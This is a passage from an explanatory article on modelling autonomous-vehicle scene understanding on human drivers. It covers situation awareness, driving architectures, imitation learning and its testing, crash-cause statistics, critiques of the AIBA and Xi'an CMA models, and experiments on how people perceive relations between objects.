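# Modelling machine scene understanding on human drivers: the cognitive science, the systems and the evidence

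## What it means to understand a traffic scene, and three ways to copy a human driver

A self-driving car uses cameras, radar and laser rangefinders to sense its surroundings, and software to steer, brake and accelerate. Between detecting objects and choosing an action comes scene understanding, which means working out how the things around the car affect each other and how they affect what the car should do next. People do this well enough that some engineers have modelled their machines on human drivers, using ideas from cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, remember and decide. It is still an open question whether these ideas make the machines drive better.

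A car is travelling along a street at 50 km/h, past a row of parked cars, when a ball rolls out between two of them. The moving car is the ego vehicle, whether a person or a machine drives it. The scene is everything around it that bears on driving, including how those things relate to one another. Most drivers would brake, because a child often follows a ball into the street. An object detector could draw a box round the ball and each parked car, label them, and measure their positions and speeds without error. That information alone would give the ego vehicle little reason to brake, since a ball is light and hitting it does little harm.

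The detector's list doesn't include a child. The danger comes from a link, meaning a relation between two things in the scene, in this case the ball and an unseen child who may be chasing it. Drivers also rank links by significance, which is how much a link matters to what the ego vehicle should do next. The possibility that somebody is chasing the ball matters more than anything else on the street. The fact that the third parked car is behind the fourth is of no use to the driver.

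### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "situation awareness" for what the braking driver has and the detector lacks. Fighter pilots reportedly used the term before scientists did, and the researcher Mica Endsley first formally defined it in 1988. Her account has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next.

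On the street with the ball, the driver first perceives (level 1) the ball, the gap it came from, the car's speed and perhaps a van close behind. The driver then comprehends (level 2) what these mean together for their goals. Because the ball is a toy and came from a stretch of pavement the driver cannot see, a person may emerge from the gap. Finally, the driver projects (level 3) that a child could be in the lane within a second or two. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres per second.

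Levels 2 and 3 depend on a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a situation works, which the person uses to predict what will happen. A driver who did not know that children chase balls could not learn it by looking more closely at the ball. According to Endsley, people build these models through experience, and the models reduce the load on working memory, which holds very little. An experienced driver recognises the pattern and often gets the meaning, the forecast and the right action in one step, while a novice has to work them out separately. The levels are not a strict sequence, because expectations also guide perception. For example, a driver who has thought of a child then looks at the gap.

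Critics call the concept circular because analysts infer a loss of situation awareness from a driver's bad response, then use that loss to explain the response. Defenders answer that measures of situation awareness can fail to predict performance, which makes the idea testable. For engineers, a more important limit is that Endsley's levels specify what a good driver knows at a given moment, but not how a person or machine should compute it. She defined situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the processes that produce it.

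### From sensors to action

The traditional design for a self-driving car is a chain of separate modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with types, positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts each moving object's path a few seconds ahead, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning uses these forecasts to search for a course that is safe, legal and reasonably comfortable, and control converts that course into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second.

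Engineers can inspect what passes from one module to the next, which is a large practical advantage, but whatever a module leaves out of its output is lost to all the later ones. If the perception module outputs only a ball moving at two metres a second, the prediction module will extrapolate only the ball's motion. Perception corresponds to the first of Endsley's levels and prediction to the third, but none of the four modules is dedicated to the second, comprehension. Designers either divide it between prediction and planning or leave it out.

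In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that the system at first had difficulty identifying her at the side of the road. After identifying her, it still failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and it did not carry out the right evasive manoeuvre.

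The alternative to the chain is end-to-end driving, in which engineers train one network to turn sensor data into driving commands. They don't have to decide in advance what information one module should pass to another, but they can't easily find out whether the network associates balls with children or merely slows down for small bright objects.

Cognitive science bears on the choice between the two designs but does not settle it. In *Human-inspired autonomous driving*, a survey of driving systems modelled on people and animals, Plebe, Svensson and colleagues (2024) point out that the modular chain matches an old picture of the mind, sometimes called the sandwich model, in which thinking lies between sensing and acting. More recent work ties perception and action closely together. Plebe and colleagues doubt that a strict chain describes human cognition, but this does not prove that such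 a chain would drive a car badly.

### Learning from recordings, and being tested on them

Many end-to-end systems use imitation learning, which trains a machine to reproduce the actions recorded from human drivers. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning. Training adjusts the network to shrink the gap between the steering angle *a* that the driver chose at some moment and the angle π(*o*) that the network outputs given the camera images *o* from that moment, for instance by minimising the sum of (π(*o*) − *a*)² over every recorded moment.

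The method has a weakness at any crossroads, because the same view through the windscreen can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither. A network that minimises squared error will output the average of the three steering angles, which may be an angle that no driver chose. Plebe and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to give the network the driver's intention as well. One of the systems they review, by Hawke and colleagues, uses a route command with three values: go straight, turn left and turn right.

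Testing the result is harder than it looks. An open-loop test gives the system recorded camera footage and measures how closely its output matches what the human driver did. A closed-loop test lets the system's actions change what happens next, in a simulator or on a road. Open-loop tests are easy to run, but a system can score well on them and still drive badly, for at least three reasons.

- Errors accumulate only when the loop is closed. Suppose a system holds a course one degree off the lane's direction. In an open-loop test each new frame puts the car back where the human driver had it, so the error stays at one degree. On a road at 50 km/h the car drifts sideways by about a quarter of a metre every second, and after five seconds it is 1.2 metres out of place, looking at views that no recorded driver ever produced.
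- Averages bury the moments that count. An hour of driving may contain two seconds with a ball in them. A system that matches the human for the rest of the hour and ignores the ball will have an excellent mean error.
- A recording holds one answer where several would do. The recorded driver slowed early; a machine that brakes later but still stops in time loses marks, and one that copies the early slowing without any notion of the child gains them.

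Closing the loop still leaves the problem of how the other cars in the simulator should behave. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulations in which surrounding vehicles follow fixed trajectories from those in which they respond. Fixed trajectories are simple but unrealistic. If the ego vehicle brakes for the ball, a replayed van behind it will keep to its recorded path, even if that path runs through the ego vehicle. Better simulations control the van with a driver model that follows at a sensible distance, changes lanes and, in the most elaborate versions, simulates distraction.

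### Behaviour, mechanism, yardstick

That last step uses a model of a human for something other than driving the car. Discussions of "human-like" driving often conflate such different uses, three of which need to be distinguished.

Copying behaviour means reproducing what drivers do, and imitation learning is the main example. It needs enough recordings of drivers braking for a ball, which are rare, but no theory of why they brake.

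Copying mechanisms means giving the machine a process that people are thought to use in choosing their actions. A designer might include an explicit store of links, such as "balls come with children", and a procedure for ranking them by significance. The AIBA model, which treats a scene as a network of linked objects, is one such attempt. A machine built this way could behave differently from every recorded driver and still count as a success. The risk is that people don't use the process, or that they do but it doesn't help a computer.

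A model of a human driver can also serve as a yardstick for judging the machine, without being built into it. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, requires a system to minimise risk at least as well as a "careful and competent" human driver would. To define that phrase, the regulation includes computer models of such a driver. One, from Japan, is based on reaction times, and its developers set its parameters from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. Wang and colleagues explain that testers simulate many versions of a situation, such as another car cutting in at various speeds and distances, and record in which of them the model avoids a crash. They then run the machine through the same set. A crash counts against the machine if the model avoided it. Models used in this way are called reference drivers, and the self-driving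 company Waymo has built one.

Wang and colleagues cite a calculation from German fatal-accident statistics that a car would need 6.62 billion test kilometres to show, at the 5% significance level, that it is about twice as good as human drivers. A reference driver model is attractive partly because it allows a comparison without that much testing. Wang and colleagues want the model based on skilled drivers in critical situations, because people show their best braking in emergencies and only typical driving the rest of the time. They also want it to be alert to risk without being excessively cautious, since a benchmark that slows too much for parked cars would lead to machines that do the same. A model of a distracted driver can make simulated traffic realistic, but it would be useless as a benchmark.

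### What designers have borrowed so far

The survey by Plebe and colleagues, published online in 2023, is the broadest inventory of the first two uses. It sorts papers by the level of the human driver that inspired them. The behavioural level is what an observer sees people do. The functional level covers psychological abilities such as attention, memory and decision making. Below these are the architectural level, which is the organisation of the brain, and the cellular level, which is how neurons work.

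A second dimension records the stage at which the borrowing happens. It can enter as data, as an implementation (a formula ready to turn into code), or as theory, usually a general account of cognition in ordinary language. The 68 papers in the survey's main table divide like this:

| Level | Data | Implementation | Theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 17 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| Functional | 2 | 14 | 7 | 23 |
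| Architectural | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Cellular | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

At the behavioural level, Zhang and Ohn-Bar trained a system only on the other drivers in view of the ego vehicle, by working out what each would have seen and done. At the functional level, Riaz and Niazi simulated degrees of fear to prevent rear-end collisions, hoping to need fewer explicit driving rules. Yang and colleagues switched between low-level controllers for steering and speed using a method modelled on the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. At the cellular level, Bing and colleagues built a lane-keeping system for a two-wheeled robot from a spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses as biological neurons do.

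The items at the bottom of the list have little to do with human drivers in particular. Many other animals also have neurons and basal ganglia, and one lane-keeping system in the survey has a 19-neuron design based on a nematode worm.

Plebe and colleagues found no unequivocal benefit and no principle behind these choices, which seemed to them "opportunistically chosen". Behavioural copying, which has the least theory behind it, shows the most tangible gains, perhaps because it fits most easily into existing systems. Many of the cellular papers contain no comparison with a conventional method, and several claim only biological plausibility. Plebe and colleagues still think human-inspired methods are critical to full autonomy. Some of them build such systems and have papers in the table, so their failure to find a clear benefit deserves more weight than their optimism.

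### The objection from crashes

Plebe and colleagues argue that human drivers are worth copying even though people cause crashes. They say the major human causes are impairments such as alcohol or drugs, tiredness, distraction and recklessness. In their view, an expert driver in normal conditions rarely causes an accident, and a machine could have the expert's abilities without the impairments.

The source they cite, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), does not establish this. It is a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, on 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007. In 94% of cases, investigators assigned the "critical reason", the last event in the chain leading to the crash, to the driver. Of these, 41% were recognition errors, 33% decision errors, 11% errors of vehicle control and 7% sleep and similar failures.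 The breakdown has no category for alcohol. Recognition errors include distraction, but also cases where drivers looked and did not see. NHTSA states that the critical reason should not be interpreted as the cause of the crash.

In one case from those investigations, a woman turning left at night with headlight glare in her eyes thought she had time to cross in front of an oncoming Honda. The Honda's driver, who was talking to a passenger, assumed that she would stop. Each driver wrongly predicted what the other would do, and impairment had little to do with it.

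More recent American figures do not settle whether "most" is right. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) reports that 30% of road deaths in 2024 were in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, but does not claim that alcohol caused them. Police reports mention distraction in 12% of crashes, according to NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026), but reporting is patchy, and an estimate from observing drivers directly was 29%. For drowsiness, Smart Cities Dive reports a modelled estimate of 17.6% of fatal crashes. These categories overlap, so adding the percentages would count some crashes more than once.

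IIHS researchers used more than 5,000 crashes from the same national investigation to estimate what would happen if every vehicle drove itself, saw better than people do and was never incapacitated, but made human decisions about risk. Such vehicles would avoid about a third of the crashes: the 23% that involved only errors of sensing and perceiving, and the 10% that involved incapacitation, including from drink and drugs. The rest could still happen. Mueller (2021) lists speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%) as the most common planning and deciding factors in those crashes.

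Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies, immediately objected. It estimated that about 72% of crashes were avoidable, because its members also program their cars to avoid other kinds of error, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the lower one assumes that machines decide as people do and the higher one assumes that they decide better, so neither side was defending human decisions as a model.

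This is a problem for behavioural copying in particular. Plebe and colleagues count recklessness among the impairments, but a driver who speeds may be sober, rested and watching the road, and a machine trained to reproduce recorded driving will learn the speeding with everything else. Their reply works better for copying mechanisms, since a designer can borrow the way people anticipate a hidden child and leave out their taste for speed. Even there, it shows at most that alert people drive well, not that a machine built along the same lines would. They quote the AI researcher Kenneth Forbus, who points out that aeroplanes came from studying aerodynamics rather than the details of birds, and they accept that the first fully autonomous vehicle may take nothing from human drivers.

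## A model that treats the scene as a network of linked objects

The usual chain of driving modules has no module for comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels. Trăsnea, Pozna and Grigorescu (2019) designed AIBA ("AI Behavior Arbitration") to add one by copying a mechanism from people. They define a scene as "linked patterns of objects". Their algorithm finds the links, ranks them by significance and chooses among ready-made manoeuvres such as following the lane, changing lanes or slowing down. Roboticists call this kind of choice behaviour arbitration. All three worked at Transilvania University of Brașov in Romania, and two also worked for the car-software company Elektrobit. AIBA runs within Elektrobit's driving software.

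### Links as the driver sees them

Trăsnea and colleagues start from an account of how a person drives, in which the driver "creates an implicit system and simulates it". The driver recognises objects and their properties, works out the links between them, and attaches to each link a model of how it could develop. The driver then runs the models of the most significant links to choose a suitable action.

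Internal links join the driver to the objects the driver observes, and external links join those objects to one another. On the street with the ball, the link between the ego vehicle and the van behind it is internal, and the link between the ball and the child is external. An external link can matter a great deal to the driver, but only by affecting what some object will do near the ego vehicle.

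Trăsnea and colleagues draw a network of linked objects for a multi-lane road near an exit. Its nodes are the ego vehicle, the other cars, the lanes, the road signs and the roadside barriers. They use thick lines for the links to the car in front and the main road, and thin lines for the links to the barriers. Their stated reason for this ranking is that "intuition assumes" it.

More generally, they tie significance to the traffic rules and the driver's route, and to an idea of stability that underlies both. A driver can continue the task only while the car is able to move, both where it is now and for some time ahead. Links that threaten the car's ability to move deserve attention.

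### The steps as formulas

The paper then recasts this account as a chain of functions. The formulas specify what each step takes in and what it produces, and leave most of the inner workings open. The first step produces the objects:

obj_gen: Σ × K × M → Ω

Σ is the scene as the car perceives it, K the system's set of object classes, M the measurements, such as speeds and distances, and Ω the resulting set of objects. The designers fix the classes in advance: traffic participants, pedestrians and buildings, with lanes and signs among the static objects. Each object has properties and "methods", the programming term for procedures that belong to a type of object. Here, the methods describe how the object could interact with the ego vehicle.

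A ball fits none of the classes that the paper names, so AIBA's network leaves it out unless a designer adds a class for it. The network also leaves out a child whom the sensors cannot see. It therefore cannot include the link between the ball and the child, which is the most important one on that street.

The second step gives every link a significance:

link_gen: Ω × T → Λ

T stands for the properties of the course the car intends to follow, and Λ for the set of significances. Trăsnea and colleagues suggest imagining this function as an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. It scores each link, and the highest scores go to links with road users who have priority under the traffic rules. Because the output is only a number, "is following" and "must give way to" become scores on the same scale, and any other difference between them has to be encoded in the objects'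 methods.

Next, the system discards the objects that matter little. It keeps an object *i* if the object has a link whose significance *S* is at least *S*min, a minimum that the designers set beforehand. The objects that remain form the set Ω_S, and the system simulates them:

thr_sim: Ω_S × H → Θ × B

H is the time horizon, from the present moment *t* to *t* + δ. For each object *i* and each thing *k* it might do, the simulation returns a threat level Θ(*i*,*k*) and the ego vehicle behaviour β(*i*,*k*) that would remove the threat. The simulation's models can be equations, neural networks or fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

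The system then finds the object and behaviour with the greatest threat level:

(*i*\*, *k*\*) = arg max Θ(*i*,*k*)

The system simulates the remedy for this threat against the other threats. If the remedy works against them too, the ego vehicle adopts it. If not, the system has to propose other behaviours until it finds one that lets the driving task go on. The paper gives no rule for the order in which to try the alternatives, or for what to do if all of them fail.

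A final function, dsc: Λ × B → Δ, puts the decision into words by giving each significant object an explanation of why it matters. For example, a passenger might learn that the car slowed down because a vehicle on the left was about to move in.

Significance plays a smaller role in these formulas than in the account of the human driver. It determines which objects the system simulates and appears again in the explanation, but it does not weight the threats against one another. External links play an even smaller role. A strong link between a pedestrian and a bus could get the pedestrian past the filter, but the simulation then includes only each object's interactions with the ego vehicle.

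### Three cars and a table

Trăsnea and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a car in the middle lane of three. Another car is far ahead in the same lane. A nearby car on the left signals that it will move right, in front of the ego vehicle, and a nearby car on the right intends to stop. The three links have significances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. For each car the paper gives two figures under each possible behaviour, shown here as a pair:

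| Car | Follows its lane | Moves right | Moves left | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (0.3) | 0.2; ∞ | 0.59; 20 | 0.01; ∞ | 0.2; 8 |
| Ahead (0.6) | 0.6; 25 | 0.1; ∞ | 0.1; ∞ | 0.2; 10 |
| Right (0.1) | 0.2; ∞ | 0.2; 8 | 0.1; 30 | 0.5; ∞ |

The second figure in each pair is the time to impact, presumably in seconds, with ∞ meaning no impact. The first has no label, but it looks like the probability of the behaviour, because the first figures for each car add up to 1 and the largest always matches that car's declared intention.

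This reading also explains the decision. The system compares the impact times with a maximum accepted level, then looks for a behaviour that deals with the most probable threat. Among the entries with a finite impact time, the most probable is that the car ahead continues in its lane (0.6). The ego vehicle slows down because this removes that threat and also makes room for the car on the left, which has a 0.59 probability of moving right.

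Some of the entries for the right-hand car do not fit the scene. Moving further right, if there is anything there to move into, would take the car away from the ego vehicle, yet the impact time is 8, the joint shortest in the table. The impact time for moving left, into the ego vehicle's lane, is 30. Swapping the two figures would not fully correct the table, because a car moving away would still hit the ego vehicle after 30.

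Reading the columns as the ego vehicle's own manoeuvres does not work either. It would explain the 8, because the ego vehicle would be moving into the right-hand car's lane, but it would also mean that the ego vehicle could move left, towards the signalling car, and never hit it. The ∞ for stopping is reasonable for a car that stops in its own lane. The left-hand car gets 8 for stopping, which makes sense only if it has already begun to move over.

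These oddities do not affect the conclusion, because the example ranks threats by probability. But the formula uses the greatest threat level, and the paper does not define how to calculate it. Ranking by shortest time would put the two threats with doubtful times of 8 first. Dividing probability by time, to give weight to both likely and imminent threats, would rank the left-hand car's move (0.0295) above the car ahead (0.024). Multiplying those results by significance would put the car ahead first again (0.0144 against 0.0089). Slowing down is a sensible response to any of these threats, so the example cannot show which ranking is best. A van close behind the ego vehicle would make a harder test, because braking to avoid one threat would then create another.

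The three significance values have no visible effect on the outcome. The car with the lowest value, 0.1, still has a row in the table, so the filter removed nothing.

The procedure also considers the cars one at a time. If the first figures are probabilities and the cars act independently, the chance that the left-hand car moves in and the car ahead stops is 0.59 × 0.2, or about 12%. That combination would leave the ego vehicle less room than either event alone. An external link between those two cars ought to reveal this danger, but AIBA's formulas contain no step that simulates it.

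### Where the driver and the numbers come from

AIBA's account of the driver comes from its authors' own reasoning about what a person must be doing at the wheel. They support it with a definition of intelligence that they credit to the psychologist Jean Piaget: "the human ability to obtain stability in time and space". They report no experiments with drivers and draw on none of the laboratory research into how people see relations.

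The closest the paper comes to human evidence is a sample of how a driver might describe the road near the exit: where the road leads, how dense the traffic is, and that the car is at a safe distance from others. Even if a real driver had said this, it would only show what people can report about a scene, which may differ from what makes them brake. AIBA may still describe drivers correctly, but the paper doesn't test whether it does.

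The significances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 are no better supported, because the paper does not derive them from traffic rules, drivers' gaze, a calculation of risk or anything else. The principle that priority makes a link important is also questionable, because priority determines who should give way, and danger often comes from people who fail to give way.

In the American crash between an oncoming Honda and a woman turning left, the Honda had priority. A system in the Honda that scored road users with priority highest would have had little basis for monitoring the turning car. Trăsnea and colleagues also write that significance should correlate with threats, which would have picked out the turning car, but they do not explain which criterion takes precedence when the two conflict.

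There is little evidence that AIBA drives well. Trăsnea and colleagues used Virtual Test Drive (a full traffic simulator) and GridSim (their own simulator, which shows the road from above in two dimensions). They report only the three-car illustration, with no crash rate or comparison with another method, so the paper cannot show whether a network of links does better than a simple rule to slow down when a gap shrinks.

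Another limitation of GridSim is that it picks the speeds and steering of the surrounding cars at random, so they do not react to the ego vehicle. It therefore cannot test driving as the "implicit negotiation" that Trăsnea and colleagues describe.

### The claim that safety follows from the formulas

Trăsnea and colleagues say the main advantage of their formal approach over a neural network is that engineers can infer the system's functional safety analytically. The paper makes no such inference, and its formulas could not support one as they stand. For example, the first function is guaranteed to output objects, but not to include every pedestrian on the road among them. To prove a car safe, an engineer has to define what counts as unsafe, set limits on what other road users may do, and show that the chosen behaviour keeps the car out of unsafe states within those limits.

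For example, two cars travel in line at the same speed *v*, and both can brake at a deceleration *b*. The front car brakes to a stop, and the rear car starts braking ρ seconds later. The front car covers *v*²/2*b* before it stops and the rear car covers *v*ρ + *v*²/2*b*, so they do not touch if the initial gap is larger than *v*ρ. At 50 km/h and with a delay of half a second, that is about 7 metres. This safety result is analytical and depends on assumptions about both cars' brakes and on a known delay.

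AIBA could use an equation of this kind as one of its models, but the result would hold only for that link, not for the whole system. The simulation leaves out objects below the minimum significance, and another car may do something that is not on the list of behaviours. The models may also be neural networks, in which case the formal approach would contain the kind of black box it was supposed to avoid. In the car industry, "functional safety" usually refers to hazards from malfunctioning electronics, but none of AIBA's formulas represents a failing sensor.

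The structure makes mistakes easier to trace. After a bad decision, an engineer could check whether the car had missed an object, given a link too little significance or simulated the wrong behaviour. Most modular systems offer a similar benefit.

Checks around the decisions can also provide safety. In *Verhaltensentscheidung für automatisierte Fahrzeuge mittels Arbitrationsgraphen*, a German work on behavioural decision-making, Orzechowski arranges simple behaviours in a hierarchy, verifies them and adds several levels of fallback. Orzechowski reports safe and stable driving even at high failure rates. AIBA's formulas include no fallback, although the model clearly needs one because it searches until a behaviour passes every check.

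### Events and attention: the Xi'an framework

A group at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China also takes the human driver as its model but relies much more on learning. In their 2019 review, *Autonomous driving*, Chen, Jian and colleagues object that current systems ignore the correlations among the things they perceive. They want to replace this "data-driven" processing with "event-driven" processing, in which the car would first extract events from a stretch of time and then build its understanding of the situation from the relations between them. For instance, a string of position readings for the car on the left might become the single event "is changing lanes". They assert, but do not demonstrate, that events are an "optimal and complete" way to describe a space.

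The Xi'an framework uses events to keep a memory of earlier moments, whereas AIBA's formulas build the network from the scene at a single moment. The Xi'an framework also links objects to drivable areas, so the car represents an obstacle together with the space it leaves free.

Chen and colleagues also borrow the idea of selective attention from psychology. It would concentrate computation on whatever is relevant to the next driving decision. People need attention because the brain can process only a fraction of what the senses deliver. Chen and colleagues concede that computers could process everything, but argue that weighing every cue could make the car's behaviour collapse. That is possible, but it is not the reason people need attention, and it would need its own evidence.

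The full design has four stages:

1. A convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, extracts features from the camera pictures.
2. The system combines these with traffic knowledge, the state of the car and navigation instructions to form a "cognitive map".
3. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier moments, picks out the parts of the map that matter.
4. A procedure called value iteration estimates how good each possible situation is by working back from the rewards it could lead to, and the car acts on those values.

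Chen and colleagues call the last stage "intuitive reasoning", after the faster of the two systems of thought described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They propose to train it first in simulation and then on real roads, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. A network trained this way resembles an intuitive driver only in responding quickly and without explicit deliberation. The review sets aside what happens in the brain during intuition.

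The review presents the four-stage design as a proposal. Its measurements are for a smaller component, which locates the car by matching objects in its laser scan to objects in a stored map. A thinned-out map with 22,483 points, plus 17,756 points for the objects, was enough to replace the original map of 1,344,843 points, cutting storage to about a thirtieth. Describing the world as objects saved memory here, but these results give little evidence about whether the car would understand traffic any better.

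### What the Xi'an group tested

The driving tests used an earlier, simpler system, the "cognitive model with attention" (CMA). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) described it in *Brain Inspired Cognitive Model with Attention for Self-Driving Cars*, and its design was inspired by the visual and motor areas of the brain. They took the term "cognitive map" from the psychologist Edward Tolman, who used it for a mental picture of the layout of one's surroundings. Their map contains the objects in a traffic scene and the relations between them, such as direction and distance.

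CMA computes less from its cameras than this definition covers. For each of three cameras, the vision network outputs five numbers. Four locate the left and right edges of a lane in the image, and the fifth locates an obstacle in that lane. Simple geometry converts these into the distances to the lane edges, the angle between the car and the road, and the distance to an obstacle in each of the three lanes. In AIBA's terms, these are all internal links. None of them describes how the car ahead relates to the car beside it, so CMA, too, omits the external links.

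The group trained CMA on data from real driving, using its own test car to collect more than 40,000 labelled images and record what the human driver did. CMA therefore draws on the human driver both for its architecture, which is based on a rough picture of the brain, and for its training data. The design also lets the car accept navigation instructions, which the simplest end-to-end systems cannot do.

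*Brain-inspired cognitive model with attention for self-driving cars* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the tests, all run in simulation at no more than 40 km/h. In the first task, the car had to change lanes when an obstacle appeared at a random moment, between 50 and 200 metres ahead. The group ran six comparisons on this task between CMA and one other method, a 2015 system that also estimates lane positions and distances and then steers by a formula. In the second, the car followed another vehicle along 2,000 metres of single-lane road 100 times, with varying amounts of noise in its inputs.

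The comparison does not fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that CMA behaves much as human drivers do and makes driving significantly safer. It compares CMA's path with an ideal path and the rival method's path, but not with a human driver's, and the article gives no crash rates. The tasks also involve only one obstacle or one vehicle to follow, so they hardly test relations among other road users, which are the reason for treating a scene as a network. Still, CMA has been tested against one alternative, while AIBA has not been tested against any.

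### What came of the two projects

The 2021 article largely retells the earlier CMA experiments, and it describes no test of the event-driven design from the review.

The AIBA paper describes plans to extend the model to indoor car parks and uncharted roads, add more kinds of object and run it on the small computers that cars carry. There is little sign that these plans became a research programme. Grigorescu's curriculum vitae from June 2026 lists nine selected publications, the latest from 2025, and AIBA is not among them. Several concern networks that learn to predict trajectories or scene dynamics for a controller, including one published in the same year as AIBA. Because the list is selective, it cannot prove that the idea was abandoned, but it suggests that the effort went into learning-based methods.

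Other researchers still appeal to human cognition, now in end-to-end networks. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogAD* that most such networks do not match how people perceive and plan. Their network processes the scene as a whole before its details and generates several possible trajectories, each conditioned on an intention.

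## How people see relations between objects, and how much of a traffic scene drivers hold in mind

AIBA's designers assumed that a driver sees traffic as a pattern of linked objects, but they ran no experiments to test this. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption, mostly with pictures of household objects and people rather than traffic. They disagree about whether the visual system detects relations or supplies only objects and their positions, from which people then infer the relations. Human-factors researchers have instead stopped simulated drives and asked drivers where the other cars were.

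The psychologists' disagreement matters for driving. If vision supplies relations automatically, a driver notices without effort that one car is chasing another or that a load is about to slide off a lorry. Drivers who had to work out each relation by reasoning would use time and attention that they also need for steering.

### Telling seeing from judging

*The Perception of Relations* (Hafri and Firestone, 2021), a review of several decades of experiments, makes the fullest case that people see relations between objects. It starts from the puzzle that when an apple sits in a bowl, part of the image on the retina corresponds to the apple and part to the bowl, but no part corresponds to "in".

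Nobody disputes that people see some relations, such as one object being bigger or further away than another. Hafri and Firestone describe a richer kind. These relations hold in the same way between different things, so a book on a table and a cat on a mat are both cases of support. They are usually all-or-nothing. The order of the objects also matters, since a cat on a mat is a different scene from a mat on a cat. Order matters for many relations in traffic too, such as whether a car is giving way to a bus or a bus to a car.

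To separate seeing from judging, Hafri and Firestone compare two things a person might learn by looking at a car in a showroom. The buyer sees its colour but has to infer its fuel economy. They list five signatures of seeing:

- It is fast. People can pick up a visual property from a display that lasts tens of milliseconds.
- It is automatic, and happens even when it gets in the way of another task.
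- It resists knowledge. An illusion persists after the viewer learns that it is one.
- It changes other visual processes, as when an object's apparent distance alters its apparent size.
- It depends on tiny details of the display, sometimes on a difference of 10 milliseconds.

No single signature is enough to show that a process is seeing, since reflexes are also fast and stereotyping can be automatic. Hafri and Firestone count a process as seeing if it has most or all of the five signatures, and they acknowledge that few relations have yet passed every test.

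Containment has passed several perceptual tests. In one, people saw two circles that could be one inside the other, overlapping, touching or side by side, and reported whether the next display was the same. They were better at noticing changes between these categories, such as from containment to overlap, than changes within one. The evidence for support comes from visual search. People find an unstable object among stable ones faster than the reverse, and vision scientists treat this kind of asymmetry as a mark of a basic visual feature.

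The most striking evidence concerns causation. When one disc moves up to another and stops just as the second starts to move, viewers see the first disc push the second. After watching many such collisions, they tend to see an ambiguous event as one disc passing the other. This after-effect occurs only at the place on the retina where the collisions appeared. Hafri and Firestone know of no form of reasoning that depends on retinal position.

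Chasing is the relation most like those in traffic, because it holds between objects at a distance. In one study, participants steered a disc around a screen in a foraging task while dart shapes moved about. The darts were irrelevant to the task, but participants foraged worse when the darts pointed at their disc, as if chasing it, than when the darts pointed elsewhere. In another study, the impression of a chase broke down when thin lines joined the pursuer and the pursued to other objects, so people seem to see chasing only between separate objects.

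### Who does what to whom

Viewers also quickly recognise the roles in an event. Researchers call the one doing the action the agent and the one acted on the patient. *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension* describes a 2013 experiment in which Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed people events for 37 or 73 milliseconds, then asked about the action, the agent or the patient. People could recognise all three even at 37 milliseconds, which is less time than the eye normally rests on one spot.

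Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland (2018) tested whether people register who is acting on whom when they have no reason to. Participants saw a rapid series of photographs in which one person did something to another, such as biting or tickling, and only had to report whether the person in a shirt of a given colour was on the left or the right. They answered more slowly when that person had switched between agent (the one acting) and patient (the one acted on) since the previous photograph. The delay appeared even when the action had changed from biting to tickling, so it did not depend on a particular action.

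The delay was about 6 milliseconds, far too short to matter for braking, since a car at 50 km/h travels only 8 centimetres in that time. It interests psychologists because any delay suggests that people had registered a role nobody asked them about.

It is easier to recognise who is acting on whom from people's bodies than from vehicles. The agents in these photographs tended to face the patient with outstretched arms, whereas a still picture of two cars at a junction contains much less information about which one is yielding.

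### Mistaking one container for another

If people represent "in" separately from the objects involved, they should sometimes confuse two scenes that share only that relation. In *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024) tested this with 11 pairs of household objects. They photographed each pair with the smaller object inside the larger one, and again with it resting on top.

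Participants memorised a target picture, such as a phone in a basket, then watched a stream of pictures and pressed one key for the target and another for anything else. They had about a second to answer, and the instructions did not mention "in" or "on". The 169 people in the main analysis correctly rejected 98% of the other pictures. They wrongly accepted pictures with the target's relation more often than pictures without it (p = 0.006). For example, someone looking for the phone in the basket was more likely to accept a knife in a cup than a marker on a rubbish bin.

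Participants may have attended to the relation on purpose, because the stream also included the phone on top of the basket. Hafri and colleagues therefore removed such pictures and repeated the experiment, with 196 people in the analysis. Participants could now succeed by recognising the objects alone, but they still made the same kind of mistake (p = 0.01). The effect disappeared in two further experiments, one with pictures warped as if on a rubber sheet and one with pictures cut into squares and shuffled. Both changes kept many of the original edges and textures but destroyed the impression that one thing was in or on another.

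These controls are good, but the effect is small, and objects mattered much more than relations. Participants wrongly accepted pictures of the target's objects in the other relation 42% of the time, compared with 1.2% for pictures that shared neither the objects nor the relation. Shared colours and textures probably explain much of that gap, but the experiment still gives no reason to think that people see relations more vividly than objects.

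### Building the relation in order

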